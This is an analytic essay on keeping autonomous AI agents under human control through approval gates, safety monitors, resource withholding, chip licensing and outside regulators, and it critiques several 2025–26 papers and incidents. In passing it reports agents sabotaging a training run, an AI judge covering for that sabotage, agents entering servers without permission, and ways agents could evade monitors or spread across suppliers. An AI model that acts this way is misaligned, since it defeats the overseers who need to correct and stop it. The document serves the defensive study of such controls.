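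Least privilege cannot replace independent approval. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) describes an agent whose job is to rescue a failed physics simulation at a computing centre. The agent could get the simulation to finish by accepting less precise results, or by dropping the diagnostic that shows the physics has gone wrong. The centre can deny it access to the diagnostic, but the agent needs access to the settings to do its job, so someone has to judge each change it makes to them. DeBardeleben proposes that a separate critic examine each change together with the diagnostic evidence, that sensitive changes be held for further approval, and that the component executing the changes be confined to a staging area.

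### Shutdown systems and simple controllers

Refineries and chemical plants usually have two control systems. One continuously adjusts valves and pumps to keep production running, and the other acts only to shut the process down when a pressure or level passes a limit. The international standard for these industries, IEC 61511, requires enough separation between the two that the ordinary controller cannot compromise the shutdown system.

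A shutdown system protects a plant far better when it is separate from the ordinary controller. Suppose the controller loses control once in ten years and the shutdown system fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, the plant has an accident once in 1,000 years. But if both systems read the same sensor, and in one case out of ten the fault that makes the controller fail also disables the shutdown, accidents happen about once in 92 years. Even if the shutdown system were otherwise perfect, they would still happen once in 100 years.

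A separate safety system protects a plant only if it works when needed. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a gauge stuck while a tank was filling, and the independent switch that should have stopped the flow was not working either, so the petrol overflowed and exploded.

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed a more permissive arrangement called Simplex. It lets a complex controller that nobody can fully verify run a machine as long as a simple, verified controller could still return the machine to safety. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before that becomes impossible.

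For a car approaching an obstacle, the simple controller might only brake. If the car travels at speed v, brakes at a rate a and the handover takes a time τ, the monitor must act when the distance to the obstacle is still

d = v²/(2a) + v × τ.

A vehicle travelling at 100 km/h needs 48 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. A monitor that takes a tenth of a second to react must therefore take over 51 metres before an obstacle, while a person who takes a second and a half must take over at 90 metres. The slower check leaves the complex controller less freedom because it has to intervene earlier.

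Simplex needs a safe state to return to. If the online shop's agent installs a faulty program, the company can return to one by restoring the old version. It has no safe state to return to after a payment or an email to a customer, so those actions need approval first.

### Removing a server

In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) put a gate between an agent and the cloud computers it manages. Suppose the shop's agent concludes that a server has run out of memory and plans to remove the server. The agent knows the server only by a temporary label and has no credentials for the cloud company. It sends the gate a structured request containing the action, the label, any settings and a reason.

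The gate looks up which server the label stands for and collects current measurements. A rule engine compares the request with the company's policy, which might forbid deleting a live database. Another check compares the agent's reason with the measurements, so a request that cites heavy processor use fails if the load is only 15 percent. If the request passes both checks, the gate creates a short-lived credential for this action only and removes the server. It then records the request, the verdict and the result in a log that reveals later tampering. If any step fails, the gate refuses the request.

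He and Yu prove that every executed action complies with the policy. They assume that the gate always gives the same verdict on the same input, always turns the same approved request into the same action, and has all the information needed to judge whether a request is correct and safe. They also assume that every change to the system passes through the gate, and the result follows almost immediately from this. That assumption is hard to satisfy because only the gate may hold credentials that can change anything, so one forgotten administrator password would end the guarantee. The assumption of complete information is at least as demanding, and their experiment does not test it.

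Two further claims need correcting. He and Yu state that an executed action contains no information about the machines' identities beyond what the model already had. This is false as written, because the gate has put the real server's name into the command. Their argument supports only the weaker claim that the model's request contains no such information. They also say that auditors can replay each decision from the log, but by their own definition the log stores only a cryptographic fingerprint of the measurements, from which nobody can recover the measurements. An auditor would need a separate copy of the measurements to repeat a verdict.

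In He and Yu's test of a prototype on 10,000 simulated requests, 2,500 of the requests were unsafe. The policy stopped 2,325 of these, the check on reasons stopped the other 175, and all the safe requests went through. Because He and Yu assembled the requests themselves, the perfect score probably means the test was too easy to reveal the gate's limits. Even for similar requests, no misses in 2,500 attempts is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 0.12 percent. At that rate, if misses were random, an agent that kept trying would have a 70 percent chance of getting an unsafe request through within 1,000 attempts. A gate should therefore count refusals and suspend an agent that is refused too often.

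The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds, more than half of it in the rule engine, and 95 percent of requests took no more than about 21.7 milliseconds. Over 1,000 actions in a row, the median delay adds up to about 12 seconds.

### What the gate covers

McCann's *The Two Boundaries* (2026) focuses on the requirement that every action pass through the gate. It draws one boundary around everything a system can do and another around everything its rules cover. Where the two do not match, the system has either abilities without rules or rules about abilities it lacks, which McCann calls theater. For example, a company might filter an agent's emails for confidential information while the agent can also send information through an unfiltered web browser. Knight Capital's limit failed similarly because the firm had not connected it to anything that could block an order.

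McCann, of the software company Mashin, proposes building agents from components that can only compute. A component that needs to send an email produces a directive, a record of the requested effect, the requester and the details. A single gate checks the requester's permissions and then sends the email or refuses. Since the component has no command for sending anything, through the browser or otherwise, it cannot bypass the gate.

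He supports this design with Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever do something forbidden. Checking whether a directive has the required permission is much easier, because the gate only has to read a record, not predict a program's behaviour.

The theorem is correct, but it rules out less than McCann suggests. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe, or inspect a particular email before it is sent. His gate avoids the hard problem only by checking something easier. It can establish that the agent may send emails, but not whether this email should go to this customer. McCann acknowledges that his design guarantees that a policy is enforced, not that the policy is good.

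His claim that the two boundaries become identical is also too strong. The formal definition requires that every possible effect pass through the gate and that the components can express all the computation the system is meant to do. A system can meet both conditions and still have rules about actions the agent cannot take. These rules do no direct harm, but they may give managers false confidence.

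McCann also argues against relying on monitoring. He calculates that if a monitor covers 99 percent of the routes by which a system can act, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 actions escapes it. This assumes that the system chooses a route at random for each action. An agent that regularly uses an uncovered route escapes the monitor from its first action, while an agent that never uses one doesn't escape at all.

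In 50 trial runs, the median time for an action was 0.23 milliseconds with the gate and 0.24 without it. The gate cannot have saved time, so the difference is noise, but checking permissions evidently adds little delay. The larger drawback is that developers would have to rebuild most existing agents, which mix computing with acting. McCann reports 454 machine-checked theorems about a design of this kind. The theorems assume that the components cannot act by themselves, which engineers have to ensure separately.

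### Correcting a steering command

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes the harshest assumptions about the AI system. It imagines a system with unlimited intelligence that wants a catastrophe and knows the source code of everything around it. In the paper's main example, the AI drives a car. It runs on its own computer and can send commands only to a controller, which is the only component connected to the steering and the brakes.

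Suppose the AI requests a sharp turn at high speed. A rule module in the controller calculates the largest safe angle for that speed and limits the turn to that angle. If the rules do not permit a command, the module can substitute a safe one or do nothing. Traffic experts write the rules, the responsible authority signs them digitally, and the controller rejects any rules without a valid signature. The authority can also require signatures from several people, which applies the two-key principle to the gate's own rules.

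According to Wang and colleagues' proof, every command that leaves the module is acceptable in the car's current state. They assume that the AI and the car's controls run on separate devices, that the AI attacks only through software and networks, and that people can write adequate rules for foreseeable risks. The formal version of the last assumption is that some set of rules turns every command, in every state, into an acceptable one, which is nearly the conclusion. The rest of the proof shows that the module is running the signed rules. The proof does not cover other routes to the brakes, which Wang and colleagues exclude in a separate engineering argument.

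The formal assumption that an acceptable command always exists can fail even when the rules are written carefully. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs 48 metres to stop, so if it is 30 metres from a wall, no acceptable command is left. Simplex addresses this by taking over earlier. A rule module could also intervene earlier, but only if its rules rejected the commands that led toward the wall, each of which may have looked harmless.

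In their experiment, Wang and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to find a path through small maps with blocked squares.

| Map size | Success without the module | Success with the module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

The module sent illegal moves back to the model, so part of the improvement came from feedback and extra attempts. The maps also showed every obstacle, whereas obstacles on a real road can be hidden. Wang and colleagues did not report how much delay the module added.

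### When permitted actions add up

Suppose crews want to repair both lines that supply a town. A gate allows them to switch off one line as long as the other can carry the load. On Monday it approves an outage on the first line. If it checks each request in isolation, on Tuesday it approves an outage on the second while the first is still off, and the town loses power. A gate that checks the grid's current state would refuse the second request. But it can still fail if both requests arrive in the same second, because both lines are still on when it checks them. To prevent this, the gate must count a line as off as soon as it approves the outage, before it checks the next request.

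To enforce a limit on a total, the gate needs a record of past actions as well as the current state. Suppose the shop's agent may refund up to $100 per order without approval, and the company does not want to refund more than $1,000 a day. Fifty refunds of $80 in one day would each be permitted but would cost $4,000. A per-action limit does not cap the total when the agent decides how often to act. A gate that keeps a running total would approve 12 of these refunds, worth $960, and refuse the thirteenth. If three agents share the work, the gate needs one total for all three.

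Some forbidden results can't be detected by keeping a running total. An agent might read a confidential report on customers, write a summary, put it in a shared folder and send a supplier the link. Each step is ordinary office work, but together they disclose the report's contents to the supplier. A gate that examines only the last request finds a link to a document the agent wrote. To refuse that request, the gate needs information about where the document's contents came from.

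| Request | Gate that judges each request alone | Gate that also checks the current state | Gate that also keeps a history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the town's second line | Approves | Refuses | Refuses |
| Pay the thirteenth refund of the day | Approves | Approves | Refuses |
| Send the link to the summary | Approves | Approves | Refuses if it has tracked the source |

Tracking sources is an old technique. Saltzer and Schroeder describe ADEPT, a system that labelled every new file with the highest secrecy level among the data used to create it. But such labels spread. If the agent reads one confidential file, everything it writes afterwards may count as confidential, and soon it cannot send anything. Somebody must then have the authority to lower a label, which requires another approval.

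None of the three proposals solves this problem, though all could incorporate a history. The gate that He and Yu propose would refuse the second outage because it checks the current state, but it would stop the thirteenth refund only if somebody had included the running total in the facts it receives. They assume complete information, so they take this step for granted. Wang and colleagues also judge each command against the current state. McCann's gate checks one directive at a time, and he emphasises that two governed components remain governed when engineers combine them. This is true in the sense that all 50 refunds pass through the gate, but together they can still break a rule that no single refund broke.

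In a small pilot, the developer of a gate that keeps a history tested it against a gate that judges each call alone and against having no gate. He used four harmful sequences of actions and four similar legitimate tasks, with imitation email, server, code and payment services, and ran each once under each arrangement, for a total of 24 runs. With no gate, all four harmful sequences succeeded. With the gate that judged each call alone, three succeeded and the model abandoned the fourth by itself, so the gate stopped none. The gate with a history stopped all four. The legitimate tasks succeeded under every arrangement.

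This is weak evidence about how well such gates work. The developer designed the gate, the harmful sequences and the legitimate tasks, and used only one inexpensive model. Even if the four harmful sequences had been a random sample of real dangers, a gate that misses half of such dangers could still have caught all four. The pilot mainly illustrates that checking steps separately can miss their combined effect, which the refund example establishes without an experiment.

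Anyone who keeps a history must also decide how far back to look. If the refund total resets at midnight, an agent that stays just under the limit each day can pay out almost $365,000 a year. DeBardeleben therefore wants auditors to examine long sequences of decisions for signs that an agent's authority is growing or that the institution is losing its ability to reconstruct and undo the agent's work. An auditor may notice a pattern that no rule covers, but only after many of the steps have taken effect.

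### Who should run the gate

An approval gate is of little use if the people who profit from the agent can switch it off. *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) argues that governance housed with the system it judges is not independent and therefore isn't governance. Sawaf compares it to a football team that referees its own match. He wants an outside body to supply and maintain a layer that examines everything passing between an AI system and its users. The layer would work at the system's own speed, and outsiders could inspect its decisions.

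His comparison with a referee bears on whether a company's own gate deserves to be called governance, but not on how many harmful actions the gate stops. His argument about shared failures is stronger. If a model judges its own outputs and then drifts or comes under someone else's control, its judgement is compromised too, just as a faulty sensor affects both systems in the plant where they share it.

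An approver can be partly independent, however. A rule engine on a separate computer does not drift when the model does, even if the same company owns both, but a manager facing a deadline can still disable it. That manager could not disable a judge run by an outside firm, but if the judge used the same language model, it would share the model's blind spots. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge declined to report this because it shared the objection. He concludes that a reviewer needs a different task or independent information, and sometimes a separately built system.

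A person can also share blind spots with a program. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 planted commands. If the testers' errors had been independent of the program's, the testers should have caught about 16 of those, but they caught six. The commands the program missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. Multiplying the two error rates would therefore have overstated how safe the two checks were together.

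Sawaf points to other fields that have rejected self-judgement. Financial auditors cannot be employees of the firm they audit, supervisors, not banks, decide whether a bank has enough capital, and the US drug regulator evaluates trial data before a medicine reaches patients. These are good precedents for an outside decision but not for complete separation, because drug companies usually run the trials the regulator evaluates and audited firms pay their auditors. For AI agents, a similar compromise would let the operator run a fast gate on its own computers, while an outside body approved the rules, tested the gate with planted requests and had to consent before anyone turned it off.

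Sawaf faults regulation for reaching AI systems only through their providers' cooperation, but his own layer also depends on cooperation, because it works only if the operator sends the system's traffic through it. An operator who refuses, or a thief who has copied the model, can run the system without it. Only a law with inspections could compel operators, and even that would not stop a thief. Sawaf has not tested the layer and treats testing as a separate research task.

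### People as approvers

Anthropic's testers approved more dangerous commands as a session went on. Operators can't solve this by asking people to concentrate, because there are too many requests and too few of them are harmful. A person who spends two minutes on each request can review 180 in a six-hour day, while an agent that makes one request a minute produces 1,440 a day. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer sees a harmful one about every five or six days, with hundreds of harmless ones in between.

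A human approver is therefore most useful for a few decisions that software has selected in advance, such as those Shu and Wei's first boundary would reserve for people. The approver also needs information that does not come from the agent, enough time to use it, and an employer who accepts refusals. The grid's control room has all three, since its engineers read their own instruments and most repairs can wait a day.

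Nuclear powers have made the best-known promises to keep a human approver. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep humans in control of and involved in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. Both are political promises that include no way for outsiders to verify compliance.

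The 2022 declaration is broader because it also covers the information a leader relies on. A president who makes the final decision may have little real control if an AI system has misread the radar. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and partly because ground radar showed none. He had evidence from outside the system, and an approver with only the system's own report would have had much less reason to doubt it. This one case does not show that officers would usually judge as well as he did.

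The president also has little time to decide, because a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between Russia and the United States, and detecting it and briefing the president use up much of that. Under the two-key rule, American missile officers must act together to launch, which prevents one of them from doing so alone, but the president can give the order without anyone else's consent.

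## Keeping compute, money and self-modification in other hands

An approver who lets one harmful action through can still prevent the next if someone other than the agent controls what the agent runs on. Every agent needs computers and electricity, most need money or an account that somebody pays for, and an agent becomes more capable only when its model, tools or permissions change. Keeping these separate from the agent means that another party controls each of them and can refuse to provide it.

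The times in this table are rough estimates for someone who has already decided to refuse. They leave out the time it takes to notice a problem.

| Resource | Who can withhold it | How quickly | What would defeat the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The owner of the machines | Seconds for a known machine, days if nobody knows where every copy runs | Copies on someone else's machines |
| Cloud accounts | The cloud company or the customer's administrator | Minutes | A second account, or credentials that nobody has revoked |
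| Payments | The bank, card company or wallet provider | Seconds for a new payment | Services paid for in advance, or a wallet whose keys the agent holds |
| Energy | The site's operator or the electricity company | Seconds at the site, hours or days from the grid | Batteries and generators |
| Model updates | The developer | At once, if every update needs approval | A stolen copy of the weights, or changes through memory and tools |

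### Accounts and quotas

Cloud companies can check who their customers are and cap how much computing power each one uses. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Identity checks hinder agents, and the models in the RepliBench tests struggled to pass them. But the checks identify only the person who opened the account, so an agent could work through an account that a sympathetic person opened, or through one it has broken into, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

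A usage cap, by contrast, applies to whoever is using the account. If a quota allows 20 machines at $4 an hour, an agent that uses all of them for 12 hours costs $960. With a quota of 2,000 machines, it costs $96,000. Customers can often request a higher quota through software, so a company that relies on this cap must prevent the agent from making that request. Budget alerts are a poor substitute because cloud billing data can arrive hours late and an alert by itself doesn't stop the spending.

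### Spending that a person has signed for

An agent with a saved credit card can spend whatever the card allows. Some newer payment systems instead use mandates, digitally signed records of what a person has authorised. Google announced one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. Customers sign the exact basket and price if they are present, or sign conditions in advance, such as a price limit and an expiry date, if they will be absent. The agent can buy only within those conditions. It cannot raise its own limit as long as it can't produce the customer's signature.

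Payments are probably the easiest of the five resources to control at an agent's own speed, since card companies already accept or refuse each purchase within seconds, without human review. But refusing a payment doesn't stop an agent from using what it has already paid for. An agent that has prepaid $3,000 for servers costing $100 a day can run for another month. A signature also proves only that the customer agreed, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment agreed to a dangerous command.

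Some cryptocurrencies have no party that could refuse a payment. The company behind a dollar-backed token can usually freeze it, but nobody can freeze bitcoin in a wallet whose keys only the agent holds. Payment companies can't block the spending of an agent that meets the earning condition and has such a wallet, although the agent still has to find someone who will rent it a computer.

### Licensed chips and circuit breakers

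Limits on accounts and payments no longer help once an agent runs on a machine that somebody bought for it. A limit built into the machine's chips would still apply. Under a proposal called offline licensing, which researchers developed mainly to enforce export controls, a chip does a fixed amount of computing and then stops until it receives a new signed licence.

How fast this works depends on the length of the licence. With weekly licences that start on different days, chips would run for another three and a half days on average after the authority refused all renewals, and for a week at most. Hourly licences would stop the chips sooner, but a fault at the authority could then, within an hour, stop every hospital and bank that uses them. A thief with the signing key could also license any chip. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued in August 2025 that kill switches in chips would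 be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. This objection is serious for a remote switch, but weaker for a chip that only counts its own operations and receives its licence by hand.

Electricity companies can disconnect a whole site, and a 2025 Texas law requires new sites that draw at least 75 megawatts to make this possible in a grid emergency. But data centres have batteries and diesel generators that can often keep them running for a day or more. Only people on the site can therefore stop the machines in seconds, and only if their switches work without the software that the AI controls.

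### Choosing what to withhold

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) gives officials a method for deciding what an AI system should have. Researchers disagree about which capabilities lead to loss of control and at what level, so the method focuses on three things outside the model that people can change now.

The deployment context is what the system is used for and the environment it operates in. A system that scans old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps choose targets. Affordances, as in Bengio's account, are means of acting, such as internet access. Permissions are what the system may do with them. For example, an agent might be able to read posts on a social media site but have no permission to publish.

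Stix and colleagues would ask whether the task requires each affordance and what else it makes possible, and then cut permissions to the minimum. Their example of a risky affordance is the ability to create cloud accounts and manage credentials, which a system could use to allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. The online shop's agent can diagnose a slow server without either ability, so the company loses little by withholding them. Stix and colleagues would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

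Officials can't follow the advice to consider every action an affordance could enable if an agent can run any program, because the list is endless. Removing an affordance is also safer than forbidding its use, because a prohibition works only if something enforces it. OpenAI's agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's servers in July, but could reach them.

Stix and colleagues expect their method to become less effective over time, because restrictions make systems less useful and a more capable AI might persuade people to lift them. They predict that society will reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has or could get enough access and capability to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. In their diagram of possible futures, most paths from that state end badly. However, they don't estimate how likely each path is, so their argument is more useful as a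 reason to keep checking permissions than as a forecast.

### Approving new permissions and training runs

A single new permission can give an agent much more power than the request suggests. The shop's agent might have no right to make payments and ask only to edit a maintenance script. If that script runs every night under the finance department's credentials, approving the request would let the agent pay anyone. The approver has to work out everything the agent could reach with the new permission, including further permissions it could obtain. As Shu and Wei's limit on self-expansion implies, the approver should be outside the team that wants the agent to work faster.

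Large training runs take weeks, which gives an outside approver more time. A run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations on 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, takes

10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. An approver could release the compute in ten portions, each lasting about three days, and have someone test the model before releasing the next. This would slow an AI system that was helping to train its successor. It would do nothing about actions a model takes with its tools in the meantime, and OpenAI traced the first message between its supposedly isolated agents to a training run.

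Governments have mostly put their checks later in the process. Under a US executive order of 2 June, developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models (Stanger, 2026, *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*). By then the training is largely over. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI calls for California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, to add an earlier check by requiring monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing. This monitoring would reveal problems sooner, but it would not give an outsider the power to stop the run.

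### An AI that runs its own data centre

This kind of separation is hardest when an AI system manages the machines, power and cooling it depends on. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) sets out a design for a data centre managed this way. Cruzes is concerned with whether countries and companies can operate AI without depending on foreign suppliers, and he doesn't discuss an AI that resists its operators. But his design shows in unusual detail where people would remain in charge.

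Separate agents manage job scheduling, electricity, cooling and network routes, but they can only propose actions. A coordinating layer checks whether the proposals are compatible with one another and with the limits the human operators have set, for example on water use or carbon emissions. A digital twin, a simulation constantly updated with measurements from the real site, then tests the combined plan. If the plan passes, the twin issues a certificate, and no command should reach the equipment without one. Language models only translate the operators' wishes into precise objectives and explain decisions.

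If the agents try to move a job because one site is short of water, but the job would push the only other site over its carbon limit, no plan satisfies both limits. The coordinating layer then changes nothing and sends the conflict to a human operator, who may relax one of the limits.

That is Cruzes's main rule, but his instructions for when no plan satisfies every limit partly contradict it. The system then moves any portable job to the least constrained site and logs the relaxed limit for the operator to review, so the operator learns of the decision after the system has made it. His rule for a failure of the digital twin is much safer because the agents have less freedom when that check is lost. Until the twin works again, the system may not increase its power use, move jobs or change routes.

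Another weakness is that the operators receive the conflicts that the system reports, based on its own measurements. If the twin gradually stops matching the real site, it may approve harmful plans without producing any conflict to report. Cruzes recognises this danger and has the system keep comparing predictions with results, but a person with an independent power meter would be a better check. He also lists decisions about expanding capacity among the automated system's actions. For an AI that runs on the site, expanding capacity amounts to acquiring resources for itself, so people should keep those decisions.

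In *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, Tao (2025) proposes keeping the final switch out of such a system. He argues that AI is software on chips that people control, so people can keep control if they manage the power switches physically and never digitise them completely. In Cruzes's data centre, this could mean a breaker that an engineer opens by hand and that no agent can close. The proposal falls well short of the complete control claimed in the title, because the breaker would stop only one site and, as Tao admits, the rule would be extremely hard to enforce given the number of people using AI, their different motives and AI's growing power to persuade them.

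### The company's own switch

An OpenAI engineer's power to stop an agent is outside the agent's decision loop. But that power belongs to a company that earns money from AI and has competitors, and those interests can influence when anyone uses it.

OpenAI used this power in 2026. In August it announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release while it made its research systems more secure. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The company reported great expense and delay, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitored.

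In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access without permission. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences, and it closed the ways out that they found.

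OpenAI decided when each pause began, which work it covered and what would end it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, the outside organisations that had investigated the July incident, described further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, and training had been running for three weeks. They had some power to inspect the company but could not withhold anything from it.

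A voluntary pause also doesn't bind competitors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued days before OpenAI's August announcement that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its own safeguards held, citing a 186-page risk report. Anthropic may have been right about its own systems, but a company that pauses alone still loses time to those that continue.

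Stanger doubts that a company can create an effective overseer for itself. She cites the Oversight Board, which Facebook established in 2020 to review its decisions about users' posts and eventually funded with more than $200 million. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. She argues that a company that creates an overseer also decides what the overseer may review and for how long.

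Her argument applies less to faults that the company wants to stop. OpenAI had no interest in its agents breaking into Hugging Face, so a security team with clear authority could have been independent enough to stop them. That team would be in a much weaker position if the company wanted to continue a profitable but risky run. The separation could also weaken because OpenAI expects AI models soon to do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If similar models monitor one another and decide when to alert people, those outside the loop will learn only what the models report.

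### How fast governments can act

The United States showed in June 2026 that a government can cut off users' access to an AI model within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it disabled both models for all customers and announced this the same evening. The order also covered access through other companies, and NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) mentions Amazon's cloud service among the places where the models went offline.

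Any agent that relied on paid access to one of those models lost it that evening, however many machines it had copied itself to. But Anthropic's other models remained available, so an agent that could switch models could keep running. The order was also aimed at foreign users, not at an out-of-control system, and it still allowed American employees to run the models inside the company.

The European Commission has broader powers but has used them more slowly. In May 2026 it still depended on companies to offer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that it had met Anthropic four or five times about one model without being offered access. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose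 models, evaluate the models, require corrections and impose fines. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of control. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* notes that the EU can also bar a company from its market. This would not by itself stop a model from running in a laboratory in California.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some asked about safety and security, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, asked about copyright and training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can then evaluate a model itself. On 11 October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies. It says more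 than 30 companies' replies concerned safety, so the two accounts differ on how many companies were asked about safety.

The number of actions an agent can take in these intervals depends on its speed. OpenAI's July agents took about 2.5 actions a minute, while trading software or a faster agent might take ten a second.

| Power | Interval | Actions at the July pace | Actions at ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|
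| OpenAI's targets for an alert and a pause | Up to 1 hour | 150 | 36,000 |
| US order of 12 June, from receipt to shutdown | At most 6 hours 39 minutes | 1,000 | 239,000 |
| European requests, with replies still under review | 43 days | 155,000 | 37 million |

The three rows measure different things. OpenAI's hour is a target, not a result, and combines 30 minutes to issue an alert with 30 minutes for responders to rule out a false alarm. The American figure leaves out the time the government spent deciding. SAN's *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after historic Trump administration order*, citing Axios, reports that officials had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The European figure describes an inquiry that was not designed as an emergency stop. Even allowing for these differences, none of these powers could intervene while a fast agent was still acting.

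Law can still govern such an agent by requiring fast controls in advance, such as a spending cap, a quota or an automatic pause. A regulator could then spend months checking that they work. Cruzes makes a similar point about environmental rules. An annual report reveals excess emissions long after they occur, so he wants the control system to check limits before each action, at the speed of the process they govern.

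### Too many suppliers, or too few

An agent that one cloud company rejects can try another. If each company independently has a 90 percent chance of recognising and refusing the agent, the chance that all of them refuse it is 59 percent with five companies and 35 percent with ten. The agent's ability to try many companies is the main objection to relying on suppliers, and it resembles Qu and colleagues' argument that an agent can survive by spreading across providers.

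The objection holds only for suppliers that can replace one another. An agent that needs a cloud company, a payment company and a model supplier at the same time stops if any one of them refuses. If each independently has an even chance of refusing, at least one does so 87.5 percent of the time. Keeping different resources in different hands therefore strengthens governance, as does giving all suppliers of the same resource a common list of agents to refuse. Governance is weaker when one company supplies everything, and Stanger observes that the leading laboratories already train the model, own the infrastructure it runs on and set the rules for using it. Large customers are also hard to refuse, and she writes that one laboratory has committed $250 billion in future purchases from a single cloud provider.

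A common list, a licensing authority for chips or a single national regulator would make refusal much more reliable, but whoever controlled it could cut off a competitor, a newspaper or a political opponent. The June order gives some idea of the danger, because one letter, which gave no details of the security concern, cut off users around the world from two models for almost three weeks. Anthropic complied although it considered the reported weakness minor. SAN raises the possibility that politics played a part, since several members of the administration had called the company "woke". CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports criticism of the government's choice of which organisations could have the models back. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers".

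Dividing the authority to stop a system can reduce both the risk that nobody stops it in an emergency and the risk that someone abuses that authority. A single official with the switch might respond in time to 90 percent of real emergencies and have a 5 percent chance of abusing the power. If five such officials hold keys and any three can stop the system, enough of them respond in time in 99 percent of emergencies, and the chance that at least three abuse their keys is about 0.1 percent. These figures assume that the five act independently, which they would not if one government appointed them all. Reaching three people also takes longer than reaching one, so the arrangement suits a chip licence or a national order better than an emergency stop.

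Stanger proposes a further protection for AI systems that serve libraries and other local institutions. Each system would have a cap on its computing power and a charter that expires (after three years in her example) unless the institution's board votes to renew it. If the board did nothing, the system would stop, so nobody would first have to detect a fault or win an argument. Three years is far too long for an agent that acts several times a second, but the same idea could work with a credential that expires every hour, as long as the agent cannot renew it.
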